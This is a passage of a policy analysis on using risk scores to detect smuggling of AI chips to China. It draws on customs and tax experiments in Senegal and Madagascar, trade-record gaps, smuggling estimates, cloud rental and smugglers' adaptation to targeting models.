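Nobody appears to have measured these shares for export controls. But economists have run field experiments with tax and customs officials, who also receive risk scores and decide what to do with them.

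### Tax audits in Senegal

In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) tested a risk score across Senegal's entire national audit programme. Tax inspectors chose half of the year's audits, and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The researchers' data included tax returns, customs data, treasury payments and third-party reports of firms' sales (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*).

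The audits that the algorithm chose detected 47% less evasion than those the inspectors chose, and the inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry them out. The algorithm's audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

Part of the gap may come from audits that never took place. Suppose inspectors carried out 60% of the audits they chose themselves and 43% of those the algorithm chose (invented figures, 17 points apart). If the 47% figure includes missing audits as zeros, they alone would reduce detected evasion by 28%. Completed audits chosen by the algorithm would then have found about 26% less evasion, on average, than those chosen by inspectors.

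It is less clear why inspectors skipped the algorithm's cases. Brockmeyer reported in a 2024 abstract that measurable differences between the chosen firms could not explain it. Inspectors may have known something that was not in the data, such as that a firm had stopped trading, or they may have preferred their own cases.

Bachas and colleagues also estimated that a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They attribute the results to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. No inspector received a list from such a model, and if they had, they might have skipped its cases as well.

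### Which Senegal figure is current

Some versions of the paper give a figure of 89% for the same experiment. The World Bank's version still gave it in November 2025, when Bachas and colleagues put the gap in completed audits at 18 points. The World Bank has since replaced it with 47%, so that is the current figure. The version that Bachas and colleagues issued through the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, still gives 89%.

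The estimate had already changed before that. *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021) found no difference in evasion rates.

| Version | The algorithm's audits compared with the inspectors' |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Equal evasion rates, but smaller firms and therefore lower fines |
| 2024 | Less likely to take place or to uncover evasion; similar amount detected; faster, with less labour |
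| September 2025 | 18 points less likely to take place; 89% less evasion detected |
| Early 2026 | 17 points less likely to take place; 47% less evasion detected |

Neither the abstracts nor the World Bank's page for the data and code explains the change from 89% to 47%. A few large firms can account for much of the money in a set of audits, so the estimate could change a lot depending on how the analysis treats those firms or audits that never happened. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, reran the code for the World Bank in January 2026 and reproduced every result in the main part of the paper. Their check confirms that the published numbers follow from the data and code, but it was not meant to judge the choice of method.

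The size of the inspectors' advantage is therefore uncertain, but the algorithm's audits did not detect more evasion than the inspectors' audits in any of the four versions.

### Why an algorithm beat officials at valuing property

A second experiment in Senegal had the opposite result. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied how officials in Dakar estimate the rental value of buildings for property tax. Sarr also worked on the audit experiment.

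The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods into two groups of 47. In the first group, officials valued each property by their own judgement. In the second group, an algorithm valued each property using satellite images and details officials recorded on site. The researchers also applied another algorithm, which used only remotely collected data, to the second group. They compared the results with professional assessors' values for 2,289 properties.

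The first algorithm reduced the average gap between the tax value and the market value by 45%, and the second by 56%. The second did better because officials had entered wrong details about some properties, which made the first less accurate.

Much of the contrast with the audit study comes from the data. The researchers trained the property algorithms on 4,916 assessors' valuations and could observe the true answer without relying on officials' choice of cases. The audit team had no such measure of evasion in advance. Knebelmann and colleagues point out that the audit team's formula was closer to a risk score based on international good practice. The audit experiment therefore tested something more like CBP's weighted rules than a trained model such as DATE.

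The tasks also differ, because a building's location and size are visible from above, whereas a firm that evades tax tries to hide the evidence. The officials who valued property knew less about their task than the audit inspectors, whom Knebelmann and colleagues describe as highly skilled. When the property officials valued buildings from photographs, with nothing to gain from a wrong answer, they still undervalued the expensive ones, which suggests that they lacked knowledge rather than colluded with owners.

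The algorithm's output was also easier to act on in the property study. Its estimate could serve directly as the valuation, while a high audit score had no effect until an inspector carried out the audit.

Officials still had an advantage over the algorithm for the cheapest properties, especially rented ones and those whose owners they met. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest leaving the cheapest fifth to officials and the rest to the algorithm if the government wants to avoid overtaxing poorer owners.

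Finding diverted AI chips is more like choosing tax audits than valuing property. The smuggler hides the final user, investigators have few confirmed cases to learn from, and experienced agents may know things that no database contains. Some smaller tasks, such as checking whether a declared price is plausible for a given server, are closer to valuing property, and an algorithm might well do them better than an officer.

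### A reason to look, as well as a score

*Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) studied what customs inspectors in Madagascar did with better information about shipments that already had high risk scores. It first examined valuation advice from GasyNet, a public-private partnership that helps the customs service with risk analysis. For some high-risk declarations, GasyNet sent the inspector a report on what each item should cost.

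GasyNet tended to pick the riskiest declarations, so simply comparing declarations with and without its advice would have been misleading. The researchers instead estimated the advice's effect from differences between ports and risk levels in the share of declarations that received it. The advice raised the probability that an inspector reported fraud by 21.7 percentage points and the probability of a scan by 10.3 points. Tax revenue rose by 5.2 points, a modest gain given that importers declared values that were on average 37% below GasyNet's.

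The researchers then ran a 14-week randomised trial in which the customs service's own risk unit wrote detailed comments on a random selection of high-risk declarations. Where GasyNet had given no advice, these comments raised reports of fraud by 3.1 points. Only comments with specific figures, such as prices, or references to earlier shipments made a significant difference.

These results favour systems that explain their flags. A BIS agent would probably find a note that a buyer shares an office with a firm that once shipped servers to Shenzhen more useful than a bare score of 87. The knowledge graphs that CSIS recommended can provide such explanations, though nobody has tested them on export agents in this way.

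Chalendard and colleagues also suggest that the advice may have worked partly because it left a record, since an inspector who ignores a written price can expect harder questions later. To separate this effect from that of the information itself, they marked another random set of declarations for review by the unit that monitors inspectors' performance, without giving any new information. Inspectors scanned more of these shipments but found no more fraud and collected no more revenue, so counting scans alone would have made the monitoring look successful.

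The trial came after strikes and during a presidential election, so inspectors may have expected their managers to leave before punishing anyone. Sanctions also looked weak, since only 6% of inspectors surveyed before the trial believed that the service punished unethical behaviour appropriately.

### Shipments that inspectors protected

The information in Madagascar had the least effect where potential bribes were largest. Among declarations that undervalued goods by similar amounts, inspectors were less likely to report fraud when more than $10,000 in tax was at stake. They also made smaller corrections to these declarations and cleared them faster. An inspector typically earned about $11,000 a year and oversaw the collection of about $10 million.

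Later research at the country's main port found a more organised way of evading the controls. The rules required the customs service to assign declarations to inspectors at random, so declarations from one customs broker, who files them for importers, should not go to the same inspector more often than chance would predict. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption in Customs*, looked for departures from this rule.

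A simple example shows the idea. With 16 inspectors, about the number at the port, a broker who files 320 declarations should have about 20 with each of them. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of

√(320 × 1/16 × 15/16) ≈ 4.3.

If one inspector handled 60 of the broker's declarations, the excess would be more than nine standard deviations, far too large to attribute to chance.

The declarations that were not randomly assigned carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors were less likely to call them fraudulent and cleared them faster. The scheme cost about 3% of all taxes collected, and a small number of inspectors and brokers accounted for most of the loss. VoxDev's *Corruption in Customs* explains that officials can subvert technical fixes. When a third party took over assigning declarations, the participants found a new way to manipulate the assignment.

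### How much of this applies to export controls

The Senegal and Madagascar studies do not show that American export agents would ignore a model or take bribes. BIS agents work under different laws and managers, and the main harm from a diverted chip is not lost tax. A customs inspector who finds an undervalued car can often correct the bill within days, but an export case may take years and need evidence from several countries, so follow-through is likely to matter even more for BIS.

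The finding most likely to apply to AI hardware is that a risk score's effect can depend on the official who receives it. In Senegal, inspectors carried out fewer of the audits an algorithm selected than of those they chose themselves. Inspectors in Madagascar responded to specific information, but much less when the stakes were high. Tests on past records, such as those of DATE, don't measure this because they assume that officials inspect every shipment ranked at the top of the list.

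BIS could run an experiment like Senegal's with its end-use checks. Officers would choose half of the visits and a model the other half, and the officials making the visits would not know how each case was chosen. At the 2021 pace of about 1,000 checks a year, each list would contain about 500 cases. If the officers' list uncovered 25 diversions (5%) and the model's 40 (8%), the difference would be about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. That test would use a year of checks on every kind of controlled good, so one limited to AI chips would need more time or a much larger programme.

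### Stalled cases at the Commerce Department

In December 2026, CBS News published allegations that many chip-smuggling cases had failed after investigators opened them. Boswell and Vincent, in *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had obstructed investigations. According to excerpts in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of cases about alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly halted in 2025, and frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI.

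*'This stinks to high heavens'* (Edwards, 2026) attributes the allegations to four people familiar with the department's enforcement arm. One described "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and other companies, and said officials had "macheted down" the cases after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. A former official said, "Cases died inside Commerce." A former law enforcement official said the Super Micro case also began with Commerce investigators, and added, "You don't normally bring a partner in unless you are really stopped up."

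Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation of interference in cases "completely false", and Nvidia did not respond to CBS. Lutnick says he has "nothing to hide" (Neal, 2026, *Top Trump Goon Thrown Under the Bus by His Own Team*). The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not attend a public hearing on 17 December.

*The New York Times* described one such case in November. Commerce investigators had spent months on Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that they suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's general counsel then emailed them to ask for information and said Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had given him permission to contact them. Some officials thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia might taint the case, and the government moved it to the Justice Department, according to Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia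 Intervention* (2026), which quotes the newspaper at length. The Justice Department is now conducting a criminal inquiry. Commerce announced on 23 November that it was blacklisting Megaspeed, Neal reports.

If the accounts are accurate, they strongly suggest that a lack of leads was not the main constraint in 2025. Investigators had already identified the companies, so a better risk score would not have moved the cases forward. But the accounts come mostly from unnamed insiders, and an open investigation does not prove a violation. Some cases may have stalled because they were weak, and others because BIS had too few agents to pursue them. A stalled case can also move forward after a transfer to the FBI or the Justice Department, as may have happened with Super Micro and Megaspeed.

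Risk scores might make such delays easier to see. If BIS kept a dated record of each high-scoring case, including who closed it and why, an inspector general could check whether cases involving certain companies were closed unusually often. This would resemble the search for suspicious pairings at Madagascar's port. The failed monitoring trial there suggests that such checks would help only if the auditors were independent and could impose consequences.

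### Intelligence analysts beside BIS staff

In September 2025, Chung proposed easing the shortages of both staff and intelligence by having about ten specialists from agencies such as the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency work alongside BIS's enforcement staff. BIS already has an Information Triage Unit, which reviews intelligence on foreign buyers, but Chung says it has too few resources and that much other intelligence arrives in one-off emails and briefings. The specialists would track smuggling routes and shell companies every day, so that BIS could refuse a licence or warn exporters before the chips were shipped.

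The pilot would need agreements between agencies, but Chung argues it would need no new law or budget. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence could lend secure rooms and computers, which BIS lacks. The team could also work out how Chinese buyers might evade a planned rule before BIS issued it, and release declassified warnings to chip companies and allies.

Intelligence would supply information that a customs declaration rarely contains, such as an intercepted message about the real buyer. Like the price reports in Madagascar, it could give an agent a specific reason to act. Confirmed cases could also become training labels for a risk model. But some intelligence would be too sensitive to use in open court, so agents would still have to find other evidence for a prosecution.

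Companies might also share less with BIS if they feared that spy agencies would read their commercial secrets. Chung suggests keeping company reports away from the intelligence staff and having inspectors general oversee the arrangement. A long-standing US policy forbids spying to benefit particular companies, and uncertainty about its limits makes the intelligence agencies cautious. Policymakers would need to clarify what the agencies are allowed to do.

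Chung offers no measured results, and accepts that ten people would not solve the problem of scale. The closest precedent in the proposal is the Treasury Department, which built its own teams to disrupt terrorist financing after the September 2001 attacks. BIS is in a different position because its parent, the Commerce Department, must promote American exports as well as restrict them. Chung thinks better intelligence could ease this conflict by confining restrictions to companies with demonstrable links to China's military or security services, but does not expect it to settle the matter. The department's leaders would still have to decide whether to pursue a case against an important customer of an American company.

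## What trade records do not show about AI chips

Governments designed customs declarations to collect duty and count trade, so the forms leave out much of what an export investigator needs. Some of the missing facts would be easy to add, but others are in another country's records, and some computing power never passes through customs.

### Codes that mix AI servers with ordinary computers

The first six digits of an HS code refer to the same goods almost everywhere, and each country may add more digits of its own. At six digits, the main codes for AI hardware all cover ordinary electronics too:

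| HS code | AI hardware it can cover | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Bare processor chips | Processors and controllers for phones, cars and appliances |
| 8473.30 | Boards and modules | Parts for ordinary computers |
| 8471.50 | Complete servers and racks | Other processing units |
| 8471.80 | Some servers and add-on units | Computer units that fit no other code |

Even specialists put servers under different trade codes. In March 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled on the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Nvidia AI processors. The ruling, *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), lists it under 8471.50.0150, a US code within 8471.50. But *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data platform OEC, counts servers under 8471.80. It also uses 8542.31 as a stand-in for AI chips, although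 the $304 billion of imports under that code in 2023 included processors for all kinds of devices.

Public trade totals can show that trade has changed without showing which goods account for the change. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to about $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. AI servers are the obvious explanation, but the category also includes laptops, and the total does not show how many servers stayed in Malaysia.

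Mixing AI servers with other goods under one code lowers the base rate of diversion, and so the precision of a risk model's flags. If 1,000 of the 20,000 shipments under a code contain AI servers and smugglers divert 50 of those, a flag that multiplies the odds of diversion by 11 would be correct 37% of the time among the AI servers, but under 3% of the time across the whole code. A model can recover some of the lost precision by using value per kilogram, since AI servers are so expensive, as long as shippers declare the value honestly.

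In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh used a language model to match ten-digit US trade codes with products for AI infrastructure, and found that these products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. This method helps measure trade, but it classifies every item under a code the same way.

US export declarations are more precise. Exporters use either the import tariff codes or Schedule B, a similar list for exports. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Schedule B and Harmonized Tariff Schedule (HTS) Updated* (2026) explains that the filing system rejects outdated codes after a 30-day grace period. For controlled goods, exporters also give an export control classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced chips or 4A090 for computers that contain them, which separates these goods from ordinary ones. But a declaration filed in Taiwan or Malaysia need not include this number, and many AI servers never pass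 through the United States.

A US tariff introduced in January 2026 made records more informative, but only for imports. It imposes a 25% duty on chips and servers that fall under codes 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30 and meet certain performance specifications, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that everyone who imports goods under those codes must declare whether the tariff applies. These declarations could help train a model to recognise AI hardware in other declarations. But the government's fact sheet names only Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, so goods declared "not subject" may include faster chips as well as ordinary servers.

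More detailed product codes could close most of this gap. US agencies regularly revise their ten-digit codes, which can be very specific. USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* lists a separate code for certified organic Brussels sprouts, in effect since July 2026. The same procedure can separate AI servers from other computers. A worldwide code would take longer because the WCO revises the HS only about every five years. Malaysia and Singapore could add digits to their own codes sooner. New codes would not expose an exporter who lies about the goods.

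### Learning only from the cases that came to light

A better code would identify the server, but a model also needs examples of diversion. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, lists 12 actors whom prosecutors or journalists have linked to diverted or missing chips. The list covers about 157,000 chips, more than four-fifths of which involve the Super Micro case or Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Many of the allegations remain unproven.

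Seizures provide a different kind of label. In June 2026, Malaysian customs seized 72 server units declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another shipment, declared as electric components. A model trained on these cases would learn to spot misdescribed shipments, but would learn little about a real company that buys correctly described servers and quietly resells them.

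Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it can make a poor model look good. Suppose smugglers divert 1,000 shipments in a year, 200 through new shell companies and 800 through established data-centre firms. Investigators uncover 100 of them, mostly the shell-company shipments, because those attract more tips.

| | Shell companies | Established firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All diverted shipments | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
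| Of these, flagged by the model | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Diverted shipments investigators know about | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 72 | 2 | 74 |

The agency would measure a recall of 74%, but the true figure would be 26%. Testing the model on known cases held out of the training data would not reveal the problem, because those cases have the same bias. The training data would also label every undiscovered diversion as a lawful shipment, so the model would learn to rate established firms as safe.

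The agency could correct the estimate if it knew how likely investigators were to uncover each kind of diversion. In this example, they found 40% of the shell-company shipments and 2.5% of the others, so each known shell-company case represents 2.5 shipments and each other known case represents 40. Weighting the flagged cases by these numbers gives the right total, 72 × 2.5 + 2 × 40 = 260. But the agency does not know the two percentages, and no weight can correct for a diversion method that investigators have never uncovered.

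More paperwork would not solve this. Random checks would, because they also reach the established firms that attract few tips.

### Resale beyond the first border

US officials rarely see what happens to a server after its first foreign buyer receives it. Any later record belongs to another government. Fortune reports that Malaysia, under American pressure, introduced permits in 2025 for shipping US-origin AI chips. A lawful re-export from Malaysia should therefore now leave a record. In November 2026 a deputy minister said the Malaysian government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

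Restricted chips may also travel beyond China. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, a report by WireScreen, which sells business data, identifies Chinese firms that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong. At least one says it has obtained the chips from Malaysia. An investigator tracing a server along this route might need records from four or five governments, two of which have no reason to help.

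Even when trade records are available, they show only a small part of the traffic. C4ADS (2026), the nonprofit that helped run the nuclear trade pilot, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong or China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or about 0.5% of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case. C4ADS counted only chips that were explicitly named in documents, and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the total.

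Import records are more useful when someone also counts the machines. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of roughly 50,000 does not prove diversion, and Epoch's estimate allows for none having gone to China. Still, investigators need both figures to see that there is a discrepancy to explain.

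Outside China, the new licence requirement for five countries and a duty to notify BIS of each resale could close much of this gap.

### Comparing Malaysian exports with Chinese imports

Mirror analysis, which Tchila and colleagues used to look for customs fraud in Togo, can also point to missing exports of servers. For goods going from Malaysia to China, the gap is

gap = imports that China records from Malaysia − exports that Malaysia records to China.

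Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion in server trade with Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion, a gap of $3.2 billion.

Comparing export and import records suits this kind of smuggling because the smuggler has more reason to lie when the chips leave Malaysia than when they enter China. A truthful export declaration in Malaysia could lead to a seizure, but Epoch AI notes that selling US-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so the importer has less to hide. The comparison has to cover the shipment from Malaysia to China, because the records of the lawful first sale would match.

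Lawful trade also produces gaps. Customs agencies usually value exports at the port of departure, but include freight and insurance in the value of imports. If those costs added 10%, Malaysia's $0.6 billion of exports would become $0.66 billion in Chinese records, so freight and insurance cannot explain much of the $3.2 billion. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January can distort the figures for a single year, but matter less over two years.

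Re-exports can create gaps between countries' trade records without any smuggling. Importing countries generally record where goods originated, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. Suppose a Malaysian factory sells an ordinary $50,000 server to a distributor in Singapore, which resells it to Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Singapore, and China records an import from Malaysia. China's recorded imports from Malaysia then exceed Malaysia's recorded exports to China by $50,000, although everyone reported the sale correctly. The same convention can also hide smuggling. If a server made in Taiwan is smuggled through Malaysia, China may record it as an import from Taiwan, so it would not appear in the gap between Malaysian and Chinese records.

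The $3.2 billion gap is therefore a strong reason to investigate the route, but it does not measure how many AI chips were smuggled. It also cannot show whether a particular shipment was smuggled, because published trade statistics combine all declarations for a month or year. A model could use the gap to give a route more weight, and officials could use it to decide where to make random checks. If Malaysia and China exchanged individual declarations, they could match most shipments, but China has little reason to help enforce American controls.

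### How many chips smugglers take to China

Without complete records, researchers have to estimate the number of smuggled chips from scattered evidence. CNAS reached its median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold in a year. Epoch AI, which reused these inputs, puts them at 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which multiply to about 118,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of chips per seller, where the highest figure is nearly 60 times the lowest, compared with about four times for the number of sellers.

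As a rough check, CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stock claims implied around 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they do not have, and several sellers can advertise the same chips.

In April 2026, Epoch AI added a second method. It took the chips that had allegedly left lawful supply chains, reduced the number for false or overstated allegations, and increased it for cases nobody had found:

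estimated total = alleged total × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected.

It then combined the result with an estimate based on Chinese sellers, giving more weight to the alleged cases. These are the main estimates in chips:

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
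| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

Because newer chips are much faster, Epoch also converts its total into the number of H100s with the same computing power. Its median estimate is that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's computing power.

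Epoch borrowed part of CNAS's method, and both rely on many of the same news reports, so their similar medians do not independently confirm each other. The detection rate in Epoch's formula is also largely a judgement. Its median is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. With the same allegations, a detection rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%.

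This uncertainty carries over to any forecast of a risk model's precision, the share of flagged shipments that are illicit. Epoch's median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, and its range corresponds to roughly 1.3% to 7.3%. If the same shares applied to shipments, a flag that multiplied the odds of a shipment being illicit by 11 would have a precision between 13% and 46%. An agency could not tell in advance where in that range the precision would fall.

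On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Huang had not previously acknowledged that smugglers took Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

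The testimony matters because Nvidia had the most to gain from denying the problem, but it does not narrow the estimates. A chip registry with random inspections could narrow them, because BIS would no longer have to guess how many smugglers it had missed. The registry would cover older chips only if their sellers had kept good records.

### Computing power that crosses no border

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and rented servers there (OECD, *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad*, 2025). Even if customs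 officers saw the drives, they would have no record of the computing.

A risk model that caught every smuggled server would still miss the computing power that Chinese customers rent, and much more is available to rent than is smuggled. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s from 2022 to 2025, and that about 9 million of these are available to rent. Renting just over 7% of that capacity would give Chinese customers as much computing power as Epoch's median estimate for smuggling, which excludes rented chips.

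Cloud companies could report much of what customs cannot. They know who pays for their servers and how much each customer uses, although a customer may be acting for somebody else. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, calls for know-your-customer checks like those banks make, because the US government cannot otherwise know how China uses this computing power. The November rule is a partial step towards such checks, as it requires licences for sales to data centres that serve Chinese customers above a certain scale. With customer records, a model could score rental accounts as well as shipments, but it would need new labels because the signs of a suspicious rental are different from those of a suspicious shipment.

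Trade records can also miss chips made in China, which can go from factory to data centre without an export or import declaration. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Hudson Institute reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts Huawei's output this year at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips. At about 2.5 H100s per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. This is small compared with Nvidia's output, but not compared with smuggling in 2025, for which Epoch's median estimate is the equivalent of 480,000 H100s.

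Officials cannot calculate China's total computing power by adding up its imports. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI computing capacity as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and much of the infrastructure is hidden. American reporting rules could not fill this gap, since BIS has no practical way to make Chinese factories report what they sell at home. Trade records might still provide some clues, because Huawei's future output depends heavily on access to foreign memory chips. But an estimate based on memory-chip imports would also have to account for stockpiles, smuggling and the memory chips China makes itself.

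## How smugglers adapt to targeting

Even complete trade records would show only how smugglers worked in the past. As trade changes, a trained model becomes less accurate, a problem called concept drift. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes natural drift, in which honest customers change their behaviour, from adversarial drift, in which fraudsters respond to the measures against them.

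AI hardware has plenty of natural drift. Each new generation of servers has a new price, weight and power draw, and the licence rule of November 2026 may move some lawful orders to other countries. Such changes can push the scores of smuggled shipments up or down. Deliberate adaptation is worse for an agency, because smugglers choose the changes that lower their scores. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a shipment with features x is illicit are

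odds = b / (1 − b) × P(x | illicit) / P(x | lawful),

where b is the base rate. When honest traders change their habits, P(x | lawful) changes. When smugglers copy honest traders, P(x | illicit) moves towards P(x | lawful). Once the two are equal, the features contain no information about who is smuggling.

### Changing the record but not the shipment

Strategic classification is the study of people who change the data a model uses without changing what they do. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of school admissions. The number of books in a home predicts a child's success at school, but if schools admitted pupils on that basis, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

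Their game has two moves. First, the agency publishes a model f, which gives each record +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person whose true record is x then submits the record y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y),

where c is the cost of turning x into y. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 on this scale, so people change their records whenever an acceptable one costs less than 2. For a smuggler, the limit is roughly the money at stake in getting the consignment through.

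Suppose a hypothetical model gives a buyer 60 points if the company is less than a year old and 40 if its site lacks the electricity to run the servers, and flags scores of 50 or more. A smuggler with a new company and an empty warehouse scores 100. Buying an older, dormant company for $10,000 lowers the score to 40, so the order passes and the servers still go to China. If the two weights were swapped, the same purchase would lower the score only to 60, and the order would still be flagged. The smuggler would then need a site with enough power. If that cost $2 million and the shipment would otherwise make $1 million in profit, the smuggler would lose money.

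The first set of weights might still fit past cases better if most known smugglers used new companies. A standard training method would then choose it, because such methods ignore how hard each feature is to change. Hardt and colleagues instead look for the model that will be most accurate after people have responded to it. On data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier, even when there was little gaming and the estimates of how hard features were to change were rough. But the researchers modelled the spammers' responses rather than observing them. They also proved that, for some assumptions about how hard features are to change, even a nearly optimal model is too hard to compute.

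For AI servers, the costs look roughly like this:

| Feature | Cost of changing it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Company name, age or address | Low | Another company is quick to register or buy |
| Description of the goods | Low | It takes new paperwork and labels |
| Route | Low to moderate | It adds freight charges and another intermediary |
| Payment | Moderate to high | Large sums need a plausible source, and banks keep records |
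| Power supply | High | Large connections take time and involve a utility |
| Working servers at the declared site | High | The smuggler would have to keep the goods |

Nobody has measured how hard it is for chip smugglers to fake each feature, so the ranking is a judgement. It also depends on how officials check each feature. A smuggler can falsely claim on a form that a site has 20 megawatts as easily as they can invent a company name, but a utility's meter readings are harder to fake.

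Stricter checks cost honest firms money too. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) treats the extra effort qualified people must make because of a model as a drawback of that model. A lawful start-up might have to pay for an independent report on its power supply before anyone would sell it servers.

An agency could keep its model secret, but Hardt and colleagues warn that details may leak and that outsiders can often infer them from the model's decisions. Secrecy would still slow smugglers, and not all of them would adapt effectively even if they knew the rules. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) challenges the standard assumption that people always choose their best response. A model that careful smugglers could evade may therefore still catch careless ones.

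### Spending some inspections on learning

An agency that inspects only the shipments its model ranks highest learns little about the others. Kim, who also led the work on DATE, reported with colleagues that the live pilot had shown concept drift could be "fatal to the model performance". *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) studied the problem by simulating several years of inspections in three African countries. Officers there had inspected nearly every shipment, so the researchers knew the results and could hide each one from the model until the simulated agency chose to inspect that shipment.

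The simulation started with one month of labelled declarations. Each week, DATE ranked the new arrivals, the simulated agency inspected its selection, and the researchers retrained the model with the results. The inspection rate fell from 100% to 10% over the first weeks and then stayed there. One version inspected only DATE's top-ranked shipments. Another chose 90% of its inspections that way and the rest at random. The scores below show precision as a percentage of the best precision achievable with the same number of inspections. Random selection alone would score about 10%.

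| Country | DATE alone | 90% DATE, 10% random |
|---|---|---|
| M | 51% | 55% |
| N | 88% | 88% |
| T | 14% | 42% |

In country T, DATE alone ended up little better than chance. One cause was a change in trade. For one class of goods, a country that had supplied little in 2015 was the main source from 2017. The other cause was that the model learned from a narrow range of inspections. Used alone, DATE selected goods from only 1,392 importers for inspection over the whole period, and about 12% of those goods were fraudulent.

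In a version with exploratory inspections, about 30% of DATE's own selections were fraudulent, and they covered 7,944 importers. The exploratory inspections found only about 2,400 frauds in 41,100 inspections, or about 6%, but they were valuable because the model learned from the results. With about 411,000 inspections each, the mixed strategy found roughly 115,000 frauds and DATE alone found 48,000.

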